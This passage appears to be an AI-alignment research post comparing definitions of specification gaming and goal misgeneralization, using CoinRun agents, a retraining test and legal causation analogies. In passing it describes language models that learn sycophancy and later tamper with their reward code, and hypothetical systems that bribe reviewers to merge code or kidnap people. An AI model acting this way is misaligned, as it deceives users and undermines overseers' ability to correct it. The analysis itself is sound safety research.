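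Ngo's verdict can also change with the test level, even when the training, the flawed reward and the learned policy stay the same. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. The wall reward would have produced the same agent. In an ordinary level, this agent reaches the wall and scores 10. If the wall and the coin were to the left of the starting point, with open ground to the right, the agent would probably move away from both. It would then score 0 on the written reward, and its failure would be goal misgeneralization.

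In reward tampering, an agent that alters the program computing its reward may get a high score from the altered program and a very low one from the original. Ngo therefore puts tampering in a separate category. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization, which the paper describes as learning a goal that appears correct in training but turns out to be wrong at deployment.

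### Objectives, training feedback and root causes

In his 2023 discussion of the two pull-request stories, Rohin Shah compares three ways of classifying failures. The objective-based way uses the three objectives from *Goal Misgeneralization*. A mismatch between the ideal and design objectives is "outer misalignment", and a mismatch between the design and revealed objectives is "inner misalignment". Under this classification, the wall example is outer misalignment.

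Shah's main complaint is that this approach requires guessing what rewards the designers would have given in situations that did not occur in training, such as the pull-request farm.

The generalization-based approach classifies a failure by the feedback on the actual training data. The failure is outer if that feedback was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the system generalized badly. The wall example is therefore an inner failure, regardless of what reward the code would give on levels outside training. This classification fits the retraining test because, as Shah notes, correcting feedback that is wrong only on unseen inputs produces the same system.

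This approach still requires some guessing, because judging feedback can involve actions that the system could have taken in training but did not. For example, if the Q-learning agent in the corridor with the forgotten gem happened to walk right every time, its feedback was good if we check only the rewards it received, but the feedback process was bad if we also consider what it would have received for walking left to the gem.

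Applied strictly, the generalization-based rule also classifies a failure as outer if even one training reward was bad. Suppose the wall reward is in use and one training level out of ten million has its coin in the middle. The agent runs past that coin and wrongly receives 10 points. The failure then counts as outer, although that one reward probably made no difference to the agent.

A root-cause classification handles this case better. It classifies failures by whether incorrect rewards or inductive biases were the primary cause, an idea Shah takes from Ngo's proposal about changed training rewards. One wrong reward among ten million is unlikely to be the primary cause. In the original wall example, training contained no wrong rewards, so the failure is inner. *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* also favours root causes, because the usual pairs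 of categories poorly describe failures with several causes. Shah finds the idea hard to make precise, since a failure often has no single root cause.

### Google DeepMind's 2025 report and more recent usage

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It names specification gaming and goal misgeneralization as the two possible sources of misalignment. Specification gaming occurs when the specification is flawed, for example if "the reward function or training data" give the system incentives that conflict with what its designers want. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the system learns an unintended goal that is consistent with the training data but leads to undesired outputs in new situations.

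The wall example seems to meet both descriptions. The reward function is flawed because it would reward the agent for ignoring the coin. Reaching the wall is also an unintended goal that fits all the training data and leads to bad behaviour when someone moves the coin. Both descriptions can apply because Shah and colleagues expect the two sources to combine. They illustrate this with an experiment in which language models first learned minor forms of specification gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The models later occasionally tampered with the code that computed their reward when the environment allowed it.

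The same report also distinguishes incorrect inputs to training, such as bad data or a bad reward function, from flawed "cognition" that has other causes, such as inductive biases. Shah and colleagues say that the two may not be clearly separable, and most of their examples list a possible reason of each kind. For instance, an assistant that echoes users' opinions may have received better ratings for agreeing with its raters. It may also contain some mechanism that infers the user's opinion and lets that opinion influence the answer, and this mechanism could be a result of those ratings.

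Shah and colleagues also return to an AI system that writes pull requests. In the 2022 paper, the system writes useful code in training, learns the goal of getting people to click "merge", and later bribes them to do so, which the paper presents as goal misgeneralization. In the 2025 version, the system earns reward when its code is deployed, even if the code has subtle problems that show up later. This reward was already wrong in training, and Shah and colleagues list it as an incorrect input. They also use the story to illustrate goal misgeneralization, arguing that writing good code and getting code deployed both fit the training information. That can be true only roughly, since the system was rewarded for some code that was not good.

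Usage still varies in more recent sources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines goal misspecification as giving a model a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the intended one, which covers the wall reward. It defines goal misgeneralization as drawing incorrect general lessons from training data. Whether "run to the wall" is an incorrect lesson depends on which reward we compare it with.

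Friedl and colleagues define goal misgeneralization relative to the training objective. An agent that keeps maximizing the wall reward in new levels is still pursuing that objective, so its failure would not count as goal misgeneralization under their definition.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) is closer to the generalization-based view. In its multiple-choice experiments, the reward was correct but confounded with the answer's position. The paper applies the term "goal misgeneralization" to a policy whose specification is "correct on the training distribution" and which pursues a spurious feature when the distribution changes. A wall reward is correct on the training distribution, so it fits this definition. The paper also notes that the language model literature calls the broader family of such failures reward hacking,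 a name that other researchers reserve for flawed rewards.

### The verdicts compared

In the table below, "goal" means goal misgeneralization or inner misalignment, and "reward" means specification gaming, misspecification or outer misalignment. "Not goal" means that the definition covers only goal misgeneralization and excludes a reward that is wrong only outside training.

| Definition or test | Coin | Wall | Gem | Flipped block |
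|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining test | Goal | Goal | Reward | Reward |
| Langosco and colleagues, scored by the written reward | Goal | Not goal | Goal | Not goal |
| Langosco and colleagues, scored by the intended reward | Goal | Goal | Goal | Goal |
| The paper *CoinRun* | Goal | Goal | Not goal | Not goal |
| *Goal Misgeneralization*, correct feedback | Goal | Goal | Reward | Reward |
| *Goal Misgeneralization*, three objectives | Goal | Reward | Both | Reward |
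| Ngo's first framing | Goal | Reward | Goal | Reward |
| Shah, objective-based | Goal | Reward | Both | Reward |
| Shah, generalization-based | Goal | Goal | Reward | Reward |
| Shah, root cause | Goal | Goal | Reward | Reward |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 report | Goal | Both | Both | Reward |

The coin and the flipped block are mostly easy to classify, since the written reward is either right both in training and outside it or wrong in both. The only odd classification comes from scoring Definition 2.1 by the intended reward, which makes the flipped block count as goal misgeneralization.

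Ngo's first framing and the retraining test lead to opposite classifications in both the wall and gem examples. In the gem example, the agent that stops on the empty ledge gets no reward in deployment, where the written reward is correct, so the failure is goal misgeneralization under Ngo's first framing. But the agent is on the ledge because faulty code rewarded it for going there in training, and correcting the code would fix the problem. Someone who used Ngo's first framing to choose a remedy would leave the faulty reward alone in the gem example and rewrite the reward in the wall example, where rewriting has no effect unless the training levels also change.

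*CoinRun*'s definition matches the retraining test in all four columns, but it depends on behaviour rather than on the rewards. One corridor agent, for example, lost a point for every move left and got nothing for the coin. In training it walked straight to the coin, as an agent maximizing the true reward would, but in deployment it walked away from a coin behind it. This is goal misgeneralization under *CoinRun*'s definition and also under the retraining test, because the failure persists under the intended reward. Its classification under the generalization-based view depends on what counts as good feedback. The penalty always favoured the better move in training, but its values were wrong for every step left and every step onto the coin.

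## Whether an uninformative test makes a good definition

Under the retraining test, the failure in the wall example counts as a failure of the learned goal. This result can be predicted by comparing the two rewards on the training levels, so retraining provides no new information. But a definition only has to sort failures usefully, and the test might still classify this one correctly for that purpose.

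### A reward value that training never read

The main argument for accepting the verdict is that a reward value never used in training can't have affected the agent's weights. The wall reward returns 0 for reaching a coin in mid-level, where it should return 10, but the training program never requested that value. In a 2023 discussion, Rohin Shah worried that we don't know what rewards the designers would have given in situations that never came up. One reply argued that we often do know, because we can run the reward function or ask the labellers, but that the answer doesn't help explain the agent's behaviour, so it makes no sense to classify a failure by it.

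Shah argues that a useful classification helps designers decide whether to fix the feedback or work on how the agent generalizes, and that calling the wall example a reward failure leads them to a repair that changes nothing.

*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* also supports this view. It argues that a loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce, doesn't have to capture everything the designers want, because its purpose is to shape the network. The wall reward shaped the network exactly as the coin reward would have. Judged only by how they shape the network, the wall reward was no worse than the coin reward, and neither was good enough for those levels.

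The causal argument doesn't cover planners and other agents that still consult a reward function in deployment.

### The but-for test

Courts face a similar problem when they decide whether a careless act caused a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the but-for test, the dominant test in English-speaking legal systems. Courts applying it ask whether the victim would have suffered the harm if the defendant had not acted.

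Applied crudely, this test counts every reward function as a cause of failure. Without any reward, the CoinRun agent would never have learned to run to the end of a level, so even the correct coin reward counts as a cause.

For such cases, lawyers have an "aspect cause" version of the test, in which they change only the careless part of what someone did. Suppose a speeding train happens to reach a spot just as a tree is falling there. The collision would not have happened if the driver had stayed at home, but driving wasn't careless, so lawyers test only whether the speeding was necessary for the collision. Arguably it wasn't, because the train would have missed the tree at any other speed, legal or illegal. The retraining test similarly keeps the training and changes only the faulty aspect of the reward, which made no difference in the wall example.

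Courts also struggle to establish what would have happened otherwise. If someone destroys a ship's life preserver and a sailor later drowns, a court may be unable to tell whether anyone would have thrown it in time. Training is much easier to repeat than events like these, and when the rewards agree on every value that training consults, the induction proof shows what a rerun would produce, so no rerun is needed.

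Another difficulty is deciding what to imagine in place of the act. We might imagine that the defendant leaves the life preserver alone and heavy seas destroy it instead. In the retraining test, the intended reward replaces the flawed one, but the replacement is still somewhat vague if the designers would have accepted several rewards, such as the coin reward with or without shaping.

### Harms with a backup cause

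The but-for test gives wrong answers when something else would have caused the same harm. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. The bottle would have broken without her throw, because Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so the test wrongly implies that her throw didn't cause it to break.

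The same thing happened to the corridor agent that lost a point for every move left. It learned to go right because of this faulty penalty. It would also have learned to go right from the coin reward, so the failure persists after retraining, but the faulty penalty still caused the original agent's behavior.

One way to decide which throw broke the bottle is to trace what each throw led to. Suzy's led to a rock hitting the bottle, and Billy's didn't. We can trace reward values in the same way. Each penalty the corridor agent received led to an update of its estimates, but the wall reward's value for a coin in mid-level led to no update. The causal argument about unread values is therefore stronger than the retraining result, because the argument doesn't depend on what the replacement reward would have done.

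### A result known in advance

Defining a term by a test whose result is known in advance may seem odd. The best reply is to drop the test and define the term by the fact that determines the result, which is whether the reward was correct everywhere training used it. Applying the definition then requires no retraining. Accepting this reply means accepting that retraining adds no evidence in these cases.

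### Agents that break down

A more serious objection is that the test never examines the agent. In one experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, the researchers took the agent that visits coloured spheres and turned its view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing sensible. Its training reward had been correct, so retraining on the intended reward would reproduce the same agent, and the tester would conclude that it had learned the wrong goal. The paper classifies this as a failure to generalize but excludes it from goal misgeneralization.

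The distinction matters partly because a competent agent can do more damage. The agent that followed the wrong expert collected a large negative reward, whereas an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

The two kinds of failure also need different repairs. Ngo and colleagues consider a policy that plans with two learned models, one that predicts what its actions will do and one that predicts reward. Improving the first model should help the policy make fewer mistakes in new situations. But if the reward model is biased, the same improvement could make matters worse by making the policy better at pursuing the wrong goal. The retraining test puts broken agents and misdirected agents in one category, so Shah's argument about repairs counts against it here.

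The obvious remedy is to also require that the agent still be competent and that its behaviour fit some goal. Published definitions already contain such conditions, but they are hard to make precise. One commenter on *Outer vs inner misalignment* suggests looking for behaviour that would help with almost any goal, such as not dying in a game. The CoinRun agent passes this check because it dodges enemies. But an agent stuck in a safe corner may survive just as long, so survival alone is weak evidence of competence.

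### Verdicts that change with the training levels

If the designers keep the wall reward but add some training levels with coins in the middle, the verdict can change from a wrongly learned goal to a faulty reward, even though neither reward function has changed.

This is less strange than it looks, because the verdict concerns why a particular agent failed, and the new agent has a different history. The flaw in the wall reward was just as real in the original levels, but it had no effect on the agent there.

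The reply creates a problem for anyone who reviews reward functions before training. A reviewer should object to the wall reward, since it will do harm once somebody adds the wrong levels. It therefore helps to use "misspecified" for the reward function and "specification gaming" for a failure that the reward produced. The wall reward is misspecified in both sets of levels but leads to specification gaming only in the second.

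For agents that never stop learning, whether a failure counts as goal misgeneralization also depends on when it happens. *Goal Misgeneralization* counts all of the tree-chopping agent's experience up to a given moment as training. If a wall-trained agent keeps learning after release, the first time it runs past a coin in mid-level counts as goal misgeneralization, because every reward it has received so far was correct. It then wrongly receives a reward of 10 at the wall, and from that point its training includes a bad reward.

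*Outer vs inner misalignment* offers another way to treat such agents, which its author, Richard Ngo, calls fairly speculative. Ngo asks how easily rewards received in deployment could have changed the agent's goals. If better rewards would quickly have steered the agent away from disaster, the choice of rewards in deployment was mainly responsible. If the goals were too firmly fixed for that, the cause lies in the original training rewards or the inductive biases. Ngo sees no need to decide whether "quickly" means 10 updates or 100,000, and treats the question as one of degree.

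### What the designers meant by a yellow line

Using the retraining test means assuming that something went wrong. Whether something did go wrong with the maze agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line depends on what the designers wanted, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge.

| The designers wanted | Yellow line (training) | Yellow gem (test) | Red line (test) | Choosing the gem is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
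| Any line | 1 | 0 | 1 | A failure |
| Anything yellow | 1 | 1 | 0 | What they wanted |
| Only yellow lines | 1 | 0 | 0 | No worse than choosing the red line |

Retraining can't help us choose between these rewards, because they agree on every training state. The training mazes gave no reason to prefer shape to colour, although the word "misgeneralization" suggests that there was a correct way to generalize from them.

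A definition based on consulted values therefore still requires the intended reward outside training, to establish that the agent behaved badly, but it no longer requires the written reward's values there. Sometimes this removes the difficult part. On Shah's pull-request farm, we would only have to decide whether anyone wanted the farm, not whether a forced merge counts as a reward. With the gem, the difficult part remains, because only the designers can say what they wanted.

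Designers sometimes record what they intended. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a test of Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, on expressions such as x + y − 3. The prompt contained ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns, that showed the model requesting their values and then giving the answer. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher output the question "What's 6?" before answering. The prompt also included an instruction to give the answer once the values of all the variables were known, so we can call the question a mistake without guessing what the researchers wanted, even though all ten examples were correct and there was no reward to swap.

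### Blaming the choice of levels

Many people will blame the CoinRun designers whichever reward they wrote, because they put every coin next to the wall. If choosing the training situations is part of specifying the task, an ambiguous set of levels is a bad specification even when the reward is perfect.

*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* attributes much of the disagreement to unclear responsibilities for the reward function and the training process. Its example is a system rewarded for answering questions correctly, which kidnaps people and makes them ask easy ones. A penalty for kidnapping would have prevented this, which suggests that the reward was at fault. But the reward seemed right for a system that only answers questions, and we might expect training to teach such a system not to kidnap anyone. The post proposes stating in advance which problems the reward function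 should handle and which the training process should.

Holding the training levels fixed builds this division of responsibility into the retraining test without discussion. Keeping the reward and changing the levels would give a very different result, as the experiments with randomly placed coins showed.

Many missing levels might have changed the agent, but we can blame the designers only for leaving out those they should have included. Philosophers know this problem from cases of neglect. If a gardener fails to water someone's flowers and they die, we blame the gardener. The flowers would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, but hardly anyone blames her, because she had no duty to do so. Levels with the coin placed partway through are an easy case. *Goal Misgeneralization* mentions harder ones, such as clean water being cheap in rich countries or the absence of a major world war.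 Conditions like these may stay the same throughout training, and no one can vary them all.

Designers do seem responsible for their training levels, but that is a poor basis for defining specification failure. Almost every training set lacks some relevant situation, so nearly every failure in deployment would count as one. It is more useful to say that designers can be responsible for goal misgeneralization, and that in CoinRun they could have prevented it by moving the coin in some training levels.

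### Failures with several causes

We could also stop attributing each failure to a single cause. *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* discusses a game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders used a glitch to throw away a ramp that the seekers needed. People usually cite this as an example of a misspecified reward, since the hiders earned reward for it. The post favors attributing it to both the reward and the game's faulty physics. Either penalizing the ramp's removal or fixing the physics might have prevented it.

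Some philosophers build such comparisons into the meaning of "cause". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a thief who steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because of an allergy. Stealing the cake rather than leaving empty-handed caused the illness, but stealing it rather than paying for it didn't. In the wall example, using the wall reward rather than the coin reward made no difference, while putting every coin at the end rather than scattering some of them made a large difference. Both statements are true, and we can make them without naming *the* cause.

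Listing possible causes is easier than showing that they matter. *My preferred framings* suggests that the CoinRun agent might have generalized better with a larger reward for reaching the coin sooner. This seems doubtful, because in the training levels such a bonus would favour running to the wall just as much as running to the coin. A commenter on the post objects more broadly that a list of root causes doesn't divide AI safety into problems that researchers could solve one by one.

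Shah also advises against sorting every failure into one of two categories. He accepts that CoinRun is a clear case of goal misgeneralization, but thinks the distinction is more useful for planning. Developers would first decide what good feedback is and build a process that provides it, then search for new situations in which the system would still behave badly. This is sensible advice, but developers who follow it still need to know whether a failure came from their feedback, which requires some version of the distinction.

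### The definition that remains

Putting the causal argument together with the replies to the objections gives a definition with four conditions. An agent's failure in a new situation is goal misgeneralization if:

1. The written and intended rewards had the same value wherever training consulted them.
2. The agent still has the abilities it would need to do what the designers wanted.
3. Its behaviour fits some other goal.
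4. The result is bad according to the intended reward.

If the agent also uses a reward function in deployment, its values there must be correct too. None of the conditions concerns the written reward's values in situations where they are never used.

The CoinRun agent meets all four conditions whether its designers wrote the coin reward or the wall reward. The robot that flips blocks and the agent that stops where the faulty gem used to be both fail the condition about reward values. The agent with the upside-down view pursues no recognizable goal. The agent that prefers the yellow gem qualifies only if its designers wanted lines of any color. If they wanted only yellow lines, it could not have succeeded in the test mazes, so it fails the condition about abilities.

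The definition also fits the language model in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* that learned to choose answers by their position. The correct answer to every question in its biased training set was A. A reward for choosing A would have been misspecified, but on those questions it would have equaled a reward for being right.

The definition and the retraining test give different results for the corridor agent with the penalty for moving left. The test attributes the failure to the learned goal, but the definition does not count it as goal misgeneralization because some of the reward values used in training were wrong. Calling the failure only specification gaming would be misleading, however, because correcting the reward would not help.

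### When the rewards disagree in training

A single wrong value in ten million violates the condition about reward values. Retraining then becomes informative, because comparing the values shows the errors but not how much they mattered.

Suppose 90 of 100 agents trained on a flawed reward skip the coin, but only 30 of 100 do after training on the intended reward with fresh seeds. The reward errors then roughly fit the philosopher David Lewis's account of causes in a chancy world, since failure would have been much less likely without them. But the 30 agents that still skip the coin learned from correct rewards. If they are competent and pursue some other goal, their failures are goal misgeneralization by the definition above, however we classify the original 90 failures. Correcting the reward is therefore worth doing but won't be enough.

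If the numbers were 90 and 88, the errors would have made little difference, and the designer should focus on the training levels or the inductive biases.

A tester can also correct the errors one kind at a time, which comes closer to Ngo's question of how much the rewards would have had to change. But this can miss errors that are each enough to cause the same behavior. Lawyers know this problem from cases in which two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Suppose faulty code gives the CoinRun agent 10 points for touching a gem on a ledge and another 10 for standing on the ledge. If the tester corrects only the gem reward, the agent will still climb to the ledge, and it may do the same if the tester corrects only the ledge reward. The tester has to correct both in the same run to see that the errors matter.
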